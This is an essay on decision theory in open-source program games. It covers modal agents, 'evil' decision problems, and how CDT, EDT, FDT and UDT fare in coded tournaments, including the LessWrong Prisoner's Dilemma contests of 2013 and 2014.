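In a program game, no program can do as well as possible against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that, for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. The excluded program earns at most 1 against this opponent, while any other program that defects earns 3.

That opponent identifies your program by its text, so you could avoid being recognised by adding a space. Modal agents can't do this, because they treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. But they can still reward and punish each other for almost anything, because Barasz and colleagues found that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

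Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Cooperating with DefectBot is normally a mistake, but it helps in a tournament that consists of one game against DefectBot and one against TrollBot. A program that always defects earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a program that provably cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot earns 0 + 3 = 3.

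JustBot shows why comparing programs only by their results against modal agents isn't enough. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, whose code it contains. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot and a modal agent can't distinguish the two. An ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everyone else. A standard of optimality based only on modal opponents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although only FairBot is unexploitable.

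The third example, WaitFairBot, exploits the limits of a modal agent's foresight. For a chosen number *K*, it cooperates if and only if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. In the level-by-level method, it defects at levels 0 to *K*. At each later level, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from *K* on.

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level of the level-by-level method. WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot up to level *K*, so if *K* is large enough, the agent defects against WaitFairBot at level *K*. WaitFairBot then never cooperates with it, and the agent earns at most 1, while CooperateBot earns 2 against every WaitFairBot.

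Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBots or JustBots to arise naturally. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one would actually encounter, but know of no way to formalize this. They list finding a natural definition of optimality among modal agents as an open problem.

### Extensional problems and evil ones

TrollBot judges a program by what it does in a different game, which seems unfair. A fairer test would reward a program only for what it does in the test itself. A decision problem is extensional, or "fair", if any two agents that perform the same act get the same outcome. In symbols, if *P*(*a*) is the outcome for an agent whose act is *a*, then

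(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*)).

The problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves this formula. This always holds when the world only runs the agent and does not depend on what PA can prove about it, as in the coded Newcomb problem. A predictor that searches for proofs can make a problem non-extensional, because two agents may both one-box even though only one of them provably does so.

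Even so, no theory does best on every extensional problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone made the argument in words in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, and Benja Fallenstein later formalised it in provability logic. Choose any decision theory *T* and let it face this world:

```
1  work out what T does in this very problem
2  if the agent does the same: pay $5
3  else: pay $10
```

This is the "evil" problem for *T*. Line 1 can refer to the problem itself because the fixed-point theorem guarantees that *T* has a definite act here. Suppose that act is to go left. Then every agent that goes left gets $5, and every agent that goes right gets $10. The problem is extensional, since the payoff depends only on the act, but *T* gets $5 while a trivial program that always goes right gets $10.

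*T* can't avoid this problem by randomizing, even if the world has no access to the random outcome. The world can offer three or more acts and give the higher prize for the act *T* is least likely to perform, breaking ties by a fixed order. With three acts, *T* wins that prize at most a third of the time, while a program that always performs the rewarded act wins it every time.

### What extra axioms can do

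Modal UDT is optimal in a weaker sense. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a finite set of true axioms such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus those axioms, does as well as any agent could.

A simple problem from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows why the axioms help. Going right gives 5, and going left gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Going left is better because PA is consistent, but PA can't prove this, so modal UDT goes right and gets 5 when it searches for proofs in PA. If it searches in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, it goes left and gets 10.

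Fallenstein's proof generalises this:

1. In an extensional problem, each act *i* leads to a definite outcome *f*(*i*), whoever performs it.
2. For each act, add the true axiom "a program that always performs *i* gets *f*(*i*)".
3. Modal UDT can now prove "if I perform *i*, I get *f*(*i*)", because the problem is provably extensional.
4. It searches from best to worst, so it stops when it reaches the best outcome that any act leads to. It can't stop earlier, because it would then have proved that its own act leads to something better, which is false.

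This looks like cheating, since the axioms contain the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes a version that assumes less. If modal UDT's proof system can prove what a rival theory does on the problem and what outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. Modal UDT can prove that copying the rival would lead to the same outcome, so it either copies the rival or first finds an action that is at least as good.

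Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff also found that no specially chosen axioms are necessary, because searching in PA+*n* works for a large enough *n*. In the level-by-level method, every formula without free letters eventually settles on its final value, and PA+*n* rules out the levels below *n*. When *n* is large enough, the proof system can therefore prove those final values, including the outcome of each act.

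For example, modal UDT with plain PA gets $5 on its evil problem, because it goes left at level 0, right at level 1 and left from level 2 on. A version that uses PA+2 can prove that the plain version goes left, so it goes right and gets $10 on the same problem. But the PA+2 version gets $5 on its own evil problem. Although each problem has a large enough *n*, no single *n* works for all of them.

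### Do evil problems only reward longer computation?

In the discussion of Fallenstein's formal version, one reader called the evil problem a computational trick. To beat *T* reliably, a rival has to work out what *T* does and then do something else, which takes longer than running *T*, so it is unsurprising that the rival does better. It has information that *T* lacks, but it isn't wiser, and *T* could do equally well if given the rival's choice.

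The improved theorem supports this reply, since it shows that modal UDT can match any rival whose act and outcome it can prove. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the search for a best program. A program that always goes right computes nothing, yet it beats *T*. Only someone who wants to know in advance that this program will win needs the extra computation. Giving *T* more time or more axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the result is a different program with its own evil problem. In a tournament where entrants have to submit a program before they know the games, *T* would still get the lower prize.

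A better defence of *T* is that it would have earned no more by acting differently. The evil problem compares *T* with other programs. If *T* itself had acted differently, the world would have computed that different act in line 1 and still paid $5, so by this standard *T* makes no mistake.

### Where plain PA goes wrong

In another problem, modal UDT seems to fail even by this more lenient standard. Going right pays $5. Going left pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent doesn't go left.

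The exception never applies to an agent that goes left, because PA proves only truths. So every agent that goes left gets $10. Modal UDT with plain PA goes right:

| Level | Does PA "prove" that the agent doesn't go left? | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | yes | left | $0 |
| **1 and above** | no | right | $5 |

At level 0, where PA proves everything, the agent goes left and gets nothing. It doesn't go left at any other level, so PA proves "if I go left, I get $0", and the agent chooses the $5. But going left pays nothing only if PA proves that the agent won't go left, and in reality PA doesn't prove this.

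This exposes a weakness of playing chicken. The rule ensures that PA can't rule out any act, but it does so through imaginary situations in which PA "proves" that the agent won't perform the act. If the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent, these situations are a poor guide to what the act would lead to.

The agent also has no warning that anything is wrong. *Third-person counterfactuals* looks for conditions under which modal UDT acts optimally by the standard of what PA proves about each act. The clearest case is a world where PA proves exactly one outcome for each act. This problem meets that condition, since PA proves that left pays $0 and right pays $5. Modal UDT picks the better of the two.

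Fallenstein's theorem doesn't apply, because PA can't prove that all agents that go left get the same payoff. PA+1 is enough to make modal UDT go left and get $10. But if the world depends on what PA+1 proves instead, the PA+1 version also goes right and gets $5.

For some non-extensional problems, no extra axioms are enough. Consider two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One is FairBot. The other reverses FairBot's test and cooperates if and only if PA proves that you defect. CooperateBot earns 2 against FairBot, and DefectBot earns 3 against the other opponent. No modal agent can do as well as both:

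1. At level 0, every boxed sentence is true, so a modal agent makes the same move against both opponents.
2. PA can prove that the agent makes a certain move only if it makes that move at every level, including level 0.
3. If the agent cooperates at level 0, PA can't prove that it defects, so the second opponent defects and the agent earns at most 1.
4. If it defects at level 0, PA can't prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and the agent again earns at most 1.

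Searching for proofs in PA+*n* doesn't help, because a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at level 0, whatever axioms the agent uses. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate at level 0, so they do well against FairBot and badly against the other opponent.

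## Which differences between the theories the tournaments capture

No program does best on every decision problem, so a tournament can't single out the right decision theory. It could still show where the theories disagree. But in a program game, the programmer chooses an entry and the program chooses a move, and a result about one choice may not hold for the other.

### The programmer and the program

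Suppose you follow CDT and have to submit an entry for the Prisoner's Dilemma. You expect to meet FairBot with probability *f*, CooperateBot with probability *c* and DefectBot with probability *d*. Your expected payoffs are:

- DefectBot: *f* + 3*c* + *d*
- FairBot: 2*f* + 2*c* + *d*
- PrudentBot: 2*f* + 3*c* + *d*

FairBot is better than DefectBot if you are more likely to meet a FairBot than a CooperateBot, and PrudentBot is never worse than either. The opponent's move depends causally on the code you submit, so even an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would submit a program that cooperates with FairBot.

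LaVictoire's CDT program defects against FairBot and earns 1, so a programmer who follows CDT shouldn't submit it. CDT can recommend against submitting a program that itself follows CDT because the programmer's choice of entry affects what the opponent reads, while the program chooses its move after both texts are final and treats the opponent's move as final too.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show how much a CDT agent would pay for this kind of commitment. Before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, the agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The fine is larger than the $1,000 it would gain by two-boxing, so if it signs, it will one-box, the predictor will foresee this, and it will end up with $700,000 after paying for the contract. If the agent thinks the opaque box is otherwise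 as likely to be full as empty, refusing and two-boxing is worth $501,000. So it signs, and would at any price below $499,000. Once the prediction has been made, the contract is worthless to it. An EDT agent never signs, because it expects to one-box anyway and get $990,000.

A tournament gives every entrant such a contract automatically. Cooperation between programs therefore shows that commitment is valuable, which is also true under CDT, so it doesn't by itself refute CDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a "global" CDT that evaluates acts, rules and characters separately by their expected effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act even though the right kind of agent to be is one that cooperates, and tournaments only measure which kind of agent it is best to be.

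CDT and EDT disagree again if programs can't respond to each other. Suppose the organiser accepts only CooperateBot and DefectBot, and the two programmers are psychological twins. Choosing a program is then the same as choosing a move, so a CDT programmer submits DefectBot, and an EDT programmer who is confident enough that their twin will submit the same program submits CooperateBot.

### Trying to code the smoking lesion

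In the smoking lesion problem, where a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer, CDT smokes and a simple version of EDT refuses. A first attempt to turn this into a contest might look like this:

```
1  give the player a lesion with probability 1/2
2  if the player has the lesion: make it more likely to smoke
3  add $1,000 if the player smokes
4  subtract $1,000,000 if the player has the lesion
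```

The problem is line 2. A program's move depends on its code, its input and perhaps some random numbers, so where could the lesion act? There are four obvious places, and none of them works:

- **Nowhere.** Without line 2, smoking is no evidence of a lesion, so EDT smokes too.
- **In the input.** If the program receives the message "you have the lesion", it already knows the bad news. Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT smokes.
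- **In the output.** The organiser could sometimes overrule the program and make it smoke. But the program's own decision still tells it nothing about the lesion.
- **In the code.** The organiser could give players with the lesion a different program. But a program that can read its own code would then know whether it has the lesion.

The rules of LaVictoire's contest exclude the lesion problem, because the players' outputs have to determine the expected payoffs. In a game without an opponent, each act *a* then has a definite expected payoff *U*(*a*). Learning that you will do *a* is worth as much as causing *a*, so CDT and EDT can't disagree. An opponent can bring the disagreement back, but only if its move is connected to yours through the programs' code, and a lesion is a different kind of connection.

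Everitt and colleagues state a version of the problem in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. Stroking a kitten adds 1 to a person's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of them stroke the kitten, compared with 20% of people without it.

| | Stroke the kitten | Don't stroke it |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
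| **CDT** | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

EDT leaves the kitten alone and CDT strokes it. To get this result, Everitt and colleagues give the agent a model of the world that includes probabilities for its own acts. They concede that the model will not match reality, because the agent actually follows a fixed policy. If every EDT agent leaves the kitten alone, infected or not, then the 80% and 20% figures are wrong for EDT agents, and an agent that knew this would have no reason to leave the kitten alone.

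Pombrio ran into the same difficulty in *Implementing Decision Theory*, which presents a small language for describing decision problems, Python versions of CDT, EDT and UDT, and a simulator to run them on the problems. The language could express Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and several others, but Pombrio wasn't satisfied with the smoking lesion, which needs both a written description of the problem and EDT code that reads this description and does badly because of it.

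The smoking lesion may still be a proper problem for EDT outside the contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts medical cases of this kind among the realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. People can't read their own source code, so someone may well discover a craving by noticing what they are about to do. The contest leaves out this ignorance about oneself, and with it the best-known objection to EDT.

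### Predictors that don't read code

Because of the same gap, the tournaments also miss a disagreement between EDT and functional decision theory (FDT), which chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function. MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't know anything about your decision function. For example, it might only ask where you come from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. EDT still one-boxes if the correlation is strong enough. FDT, on the most natural reading, two-boxes because it treats the correlation as merely statistical.

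You could try to code this by letting authors write their nationality in a comment, which is text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. The predictor fills the box if and only if it finds the word "Scottish". Every sensible programmer would then add the word, whatever their nationality, because that makes the predictor fill the box. The program can read the predictor's code and determine that its choice doesn't affect whether the box is filled. So the EDT and FDT programs each take both boxes, and this version doesn't capture the disagreement between the theories.

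In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog turns this disagreement into an objection to FDT. One predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. Another runs a simulation of you that is also 99.9% accurate, and the two always make the same prediction, even when they are wrong. FDT two-boxes against the first and one-boxes against the second. It seems odd for your choice to depend on which method the predictor used if both always give the same answer.

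FDT could avoid this by counting every correlation between your algorithm's output and the prediction. But as Bentham's Bulldog notes, it would then refuse to smoke in the lesion problem, since learning that your algorithm chooses smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. So FDT needs a non-statistical account of dependence. Tournaments supply one through proofs about code, which is why FDT looks more definite there than elsewhere.

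Tournament rules also stipulate whether two programs do the same thing, by specifying a programming language and which output counts as "cooperate". MacAskill argues that no physical fact settles which algorithm a machine is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours; if not, it computes the negative of each answer.

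### Counterfactual mugging as code

EDT and UDT differ only when an agent observes something before it acts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that a game in which each player makes a single choice, without observing anything, can't reveal whether a player is updateless. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game. Counterfactual mugging isn't, because the agent sees the coin first:

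```
1  toss a fair coin
2  if it lands heads:
3      if A("heads") = pay: return −100
4      else: return 0
5  if it lands tails:
6      if A("heads") = pay: return 10,000
7      else: return 0
```

A's input is what it observes. In line 6 the coin has landed tails, but the world runs A on the input "heads" to compute what A would have done.

This code has an unintended effect. When A receives "heads", it can't tell whether line 3 or line 6 called it. A CDT program that gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the final payoff would value paying at $4,950, as UDT does before the toss, so it would pay as well. To separate the theories, line 6 has to predict A without running it:

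```
6      if PA proves that A("heads") = pay: return 10,000
```

Now any program that receives "heads" knows that the coin really landed heads, so CDT and EDT refuse, while UDT still pays.

Suppose the organiser runs a thousand rounds, and the coin lands heads in half of them. A program that pays loses $50,000 on heads and wins $5,000,000 on tails, an average gain of $4,950 a round. A program that refuses averages $0. UDT pays, so it wins, but the organiser has already adopted the updateless standpoint by scoring programs on their average winnings over all rounds, which is the quantity UDT maximises. If the organiser scored only the rounds in which the coin landed heads, the refusing program would win by $100 a round.

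CDT and EDT programmers would also submit the program that pays, because they choose it before the first toss. They disagree with UDT only about what someone should do after seeing heads without having committed to anything.

The result also holds for an imperfect predictor. If the prediction is right with probability *r*, paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better when *r* is above 50.5%.

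*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that MacAskill's global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging when the coin is deterministic. Suppose a digit of π replaces the coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. If you learn that the digit is even, it could never have been odd, so a CDT agent that evaluates its whole character still gives no weight to the $10,000. UDT may pay anyway, because it can choose from the standpoint of someone who hasn't calculated the digit. A tournament that used a new digit each round would again favour paying. If it used the same digit every time, programs that pay would either lose $100 every round or win $10,000 every round, and a programmer who had calculated the digit would know which.

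The Prisoner's Dilemma can also reveal updatelessness if a program meets several opponents, because the opponent's code then counts as an observation. For example, provably cooperating with DefectBot loses 1 point in that match but gains 2 against TrollBot, which rewards it. After reading DefectBot's code, a program that considers only the current match defects, whereas one that chooses its policy for the whole tournament cooperates if TrollBots are more than half as common as DefectBots.

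### Whether winnings should decide

In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts the million in one box if and only if it predicts you would take only that box if you saw it full. MacDermott and colleagues calculate what two policies earn if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
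| **Always take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| **Leave the $1,000 only if the box is full** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the large box is full before choosing. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes pays at least as much as leaving the $1,000. But an agent whose policy is to take both boxes earns far less on average, because it hardly ever sees a full box. CDT and EDT take both boxes, while FDT and UDT leave the $1,000. The theories disagree about whether to judge a choice by its payoff given what the agent sees or by the average payoff of the agent's policy.

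In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) rejects the causalist reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards an expected act, whatever the reasons for it. A program that one-boxes because of a typing error also gets the million. Greene thinks a causalist should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

Greene compares evaluating decision theories to testing a medicine, where the experimenter has to decide what to vary. If you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gains an extra $1,000. If you vary the decision theory and let the predictor respond, people who follow one-boxing theories get rich. Greene argues that the two camps in Newcomb's problem are running different experiments, and that the second is the right one because it is odd for rationality to be a handicap. By the same method, you should smoke in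 the lesion problem, because adopting a different decision theory doesn't change whether you have the lesion.

A program tournament is a literal version of the second experiment. It also settles which moment counts when judging a plan, which was a problem for earlier theories of this kind. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if following it was best at some earlier time, but did not specify which time. Edward McClennen held that you should keep resolutions you have actually made, which doesn't help people who didn't expect the prediction. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence, but someone without evidence can't tell whether the prediction has already happened. In a tournament, the moment that counts is the deadline for entries. Outside tournaments there is no deadline, so defenders of these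 theories still have to say which moment counts.

A causalist can accept all of this and still reject the experiment. Greene's argument that rationality shouldn't be a handicap assumes that a rational act is one that a successful theory recommends, which is what the causalist disputes. High tournament scores are good evidence about what to build, but they can't show that the tournament measures rationality.

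### Objections to functional decision theory

One of MacAskill's objections is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nothing you do can affect your reputation.

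FDT recommends Left because it evaluates policies from before the prediction. At that point, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless you think the death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb when you choose, so FDT violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the best one.

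In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into it and judge them by how they do in the whole process. By that standard, Left is correct. MacAskill objects that judging acts by your earlier beliefs gives silly results. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by your earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so UDT chooses hummus too.

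Demski's answer deals with the sandwiches but not with Bomb. Code always meets his requirement, because the world's program has to create the situation. A tournament of Bomb would run many rounds, nearly all without a bomb, and a program that takes Left would win. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs would object to the scoring rule, for the same reason they reject Demski's standard.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection using a blackmail case. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT refuses, since people who would refuse rarely receive threats. But you have already received one, and Schwarz calls refusing insane. He grants that an engineer might want to build agents that refuse, if such agents would do better over their lifetimes, but denies that this makes refusing rational.

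One reader replied that a perfect blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent, so the case is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a blackmailer who is reliable but fallible. The LessWrong user dxu replied that if you refuse, you are probably only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz says he is sure he is real. For a program, dxu's reply can be literally true, as in line 6 of counterfactual mugging. The reply fails if the blackmailer predicts by proof, because the program then runs only when the threat is real.

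In another of Schwarz's cases, the ranking of the theories may depend on which rounds the organiser counts. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You believe that your father followed FDT and faced the same choice. FDT tells you to have children, since if it recommended otherwise you would probably not exist. A CDT agent in your position stays childless and is happier. The CDT agent therefore does better if the organiser scores only agents that exist, but the ranking may change if the organiser also counts rounds in which an agent never exists.

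Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A commenter on LessWrong defends the restriction by noting that anyone can invent a world that punishes agents for following a particular theory, so such worlds can't count against FDT. Schwarz replies that "depends" isn't neutral, because a causalist can call Newcomb's problem unfair on the grounds that the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. The definition of an extensional problem avoids this dispute, but no theory does best on all extensional problems.

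Schwarz also suggests getting agents to cooperate by changing what they want. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a vengeful one will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Entrants can't try this in LaVictoire's contest, because the organiser fixes the payoffs and keeps whatever an entrant's copies win. So the contest compares decision theories only for selfish agents, whereas an engineer could also change an agent's preferences.

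### Rival formalisations

Everitt and colleagues make these theories exact with probabilities instead of code, for agents that act several times and observe the results. They find that CDT extends to this setting in only one way, but EDT extends in two, depending on whether the agent treats only its next act or its whole plan as evidence.

The difference matters in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent can first pay 4 for a doctor to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten later. The agent that considers only its next act values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays. The agent that considers its whole plan knows that it wouldn't stroke a kitten and takes this as evidence that it is healthy. It values staying away at about −3.5, so it doesn't pay. A deterministic program that knows its own code can't get evidence about a parasite from its next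 act or from its plan, so a tournament doesn't distinguish the two agents here.

Neither version of EDT is updateless. In another variant, the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Both EDT agents refuse to look, because they know they would two-box after seeing the contents. The agent that considers only its next act expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. A UDT agent can look safely, since it would still one-box.

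MacDermott and colleagues use graphs in which each variable has an extra node for the rule that determines it, so an agent's act and its decision rule have separate nodes. An accurate prediction depends on the rule rather than the act, which prevents a paradox that arises when an agent sees the prediction and then does the opposite. Representing agents as code also prevents this paradox, since a predictor can only determine what A does on a given input.

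A theory in this framework can take your choice as evidence, as a physical cause, or as something with logical consequences for every copy of your algorithm. It can also be updateful, choosing an act in light of what you have seen, or updateless, choosing a rule without regard to it. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
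| **CDT** | two-box | two-box | defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one-box | one-box | defect |
| **FDT** | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

A CDT programmer who submits FairBot is following updateless CDT, because the programmer chooses a rule and the rule causes the opponent's move. Updateless CDT and FDT disagree about how to play against a twin whose rule comes from the same source as yours but isn't caused by yours. A tournament doesn't capture this disagreement, because your submission physically causes what the opponent does when the opponent reads your program or the organiser copies it. The exception is a twin who independently writes the same program, but that depends on the programmers rather than on the tournament.

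Pombrio's simulator contains this kind of twin and unintentionally illustrates the difference. Pombrio labelled one program "UDT", but it does whatever it would have committed itself to do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with the same procedure, it defects because it predicts that the other agent would defect in response to a commitment to cooperate. This is how updateless CDT treats a twin in the table.

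Updateless EDT and FDT agree in all three columns. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the two theories seem to disagree only about problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that updateless EDT could replace FDT, because an updateless EDT agent can learn everything it needs by observing similar agents. CDT needs randomised experiments, and nobody knows how an FDT agent could discover what would follow if its algorithm had a different output. In a program game, the FDT agent can try to prove what would follow, so the main practical reason for preferring updateless EDT no longer applies.

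### Captured, distorted or inexpressible

The table assumes a contest under LaVictoire's rules, with entries ranked by average winnings.

| Contrast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT and timeless decision theory, against copies, FairBot and Newcomb's predictor** | Captured | The programs make different substitutions in the same calculation, and this changes their moves. |
| **CDT and EDT, against the same opponents** | Distorted | Their moves differ, but EDT's depend on probabilities for its own output that someone else has to supply. |
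| **CDT and EDT, in the smoking lesion problem** | Inexpressible | A hidden cause can't influence a program that knows its own code and input. |
| **EDT and FDT, when the predictor uses a gene or nationality** | Inexpressible | The opponent's move can depend on yours only through the code. |
| **EDT and UDT, in a single Prisoner's Dilemma** | Inexpressible | With only one possible opponent, the program observes nothing that could change its choice. |
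| **EDT and UDT, in counterfactual mugging** | Distorted | Their moves differ, but ranking by average winnings assumes that UDT's standpoint is correct. |
| **Updateless CDT and FDT** | Inexpressible | Your submission physically causes whatever its copies and readers do. |
| **Rational acts and rational dispositions** | Distorted | The contest scores only programs, so it can't reward the best act by a badly chosen program. |

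## What happened in tournaments that were played

People have held several real contests since LaVictoire imagined his, though hardly any of the entries were decision theories.

### Twenty-one programs in Scheme

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong for programs written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it got what a cooperator would have got, and its opponent got what it would have got against a defector, so nobody could gain by crashing or by making an opponent crash. The prize was half a bitcoin.

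There were 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected with probability 80%, and the other two with probability 50%. Glass (2026) cites this result in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* as evidence that the attempts to analyse code failed thoroughly.

They did mostly fail, but luck also helped the random programs win. Each pair of programs played only once, so chance affected the scores, and three CooperateBots, which all behave identically, scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program defected in 19 of its 20 matches, though it had only about a 7% chance of defecting that often. A reader then reran the whole contest 100 times.

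| Entry | What it did | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | simulated its opponents, but always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | defected with probability 80% | 39 | 35.0 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | simulated its opponents and tried to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
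| **rpglover64** | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three CooperateBots** | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

The two best programs in the reruns examined their opponents but defected against almost all of them, so the contest mainly rewarded defection.

### Why reading code did not pay

A program that defects with probability *d* earns 2 + *d* against CooperateBot, *d* against DefectBot, and 2(1 − *d*) + *d* = 2 − *d* against an opponent that simulates it once and copies the result. Defecting more often therefore helps against opponents whose moves are fixed and hurts against copiers. Always defecting is best if the fixed opponents outnumber the copiers, and always cooperating is best if the copiers outnumber them, so a program that randomizes never does better than both.

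Selbram expected many copiers and a lot of mutual cooperation. Selbram's program was meant to copy any opponent that could quote its own code correctly, and to defect against CooperateBots and random programs. It ended up defecting against all 20 opponents. Its score of 34 means that seven of them cooperated with it, and another reader found that five of those seven would also have cooperated with DefectBot.

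Many of the programs that tried to analyse their opponents didn't work properly:

- The last-placed entry searched the opponent's code for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". It cooperated with selbram's program because it found "quine", and would have cooperated with DefectBot because it found none of the three.
- The user nshepperd wrote a variant of PrudentBot that ran simulations instead of searching for proofs. It crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own. Nshepperd had also removed the check that would have let it exploit CooperateBots, for fear of provoking programs that punish such exploitation.
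- HonoreDB's program had so many bugs that its author hastily cut out most of its features.

Randomized programs were also a problem for simulators, because such a program might cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real match.

Some entrants also guessed wrongly about each other. The user Illano submitted a CooperateBot partly because many of the strategies people had discussed beforehand tested how an opponent treats CooperateBot. Quinn wrote a program that cooperated with CooperateBots, hoping that programs using this test would then cooperate with it. The field included three CooperateBots, and Quinn's program scored 3 points less than it would have by defecting against them.

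Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The delay didn't raise Quinn's own score, but lowering a rival's score helps when only the top scorer wins a prize. LaVictoire's rules avoid this incentive by offering plenty of prizes.

The contest provides little evidence about decision theories. No program played a copy of itself, which is the match where CDT and EDT differ most clearly. LaVictoire's CDT program would have defected against everyone, much as selbram's did, so it would probably have finished near the top in the reruns. However, a timeless program would also have defected against CooperateBots and random programs. It could have done better than CDT only against opponents that rewarded its cooperation, and few opponents did so reliably.

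### A repeated game with simulation

In 2014, the LessWrong user tetronian2 ran a contest with different rules. The programs, written in Haskell, played 100 rounds against each opponent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round. They could remember earlier rounds and simulate the opponent before each move. After every program had played every other, the lower half of the field dropped out and the rest played again, until one program won or the survivors tied. Tetronian2 ran this process 1,000 times with the same 11 entries.

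Tit for Tat has a weakness in a game of known length, because an opponent can defect in the last round without being punished. A program that expects this may defect in the second-last round, and so on back to the start. Simulation offers a way out. One entrant gave this example of a program that uses it:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the last two rounds. If the opponent would defect in either of them, defect now.
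3. Otherwise, cooperate.

Defecting only in round 100 would normally earn 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points in the last three rounds. Against this program it earns at most 3, while cooperating throughout earns 9. The simulations must end because each one starts in a later round than the one that called it.

The most successful entries, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, tied for first place in 963 of the 1,000 runs. All three cooperated with opponents that would punish defection and exploited those that wouldn't. DefectBot never got past the first stage.

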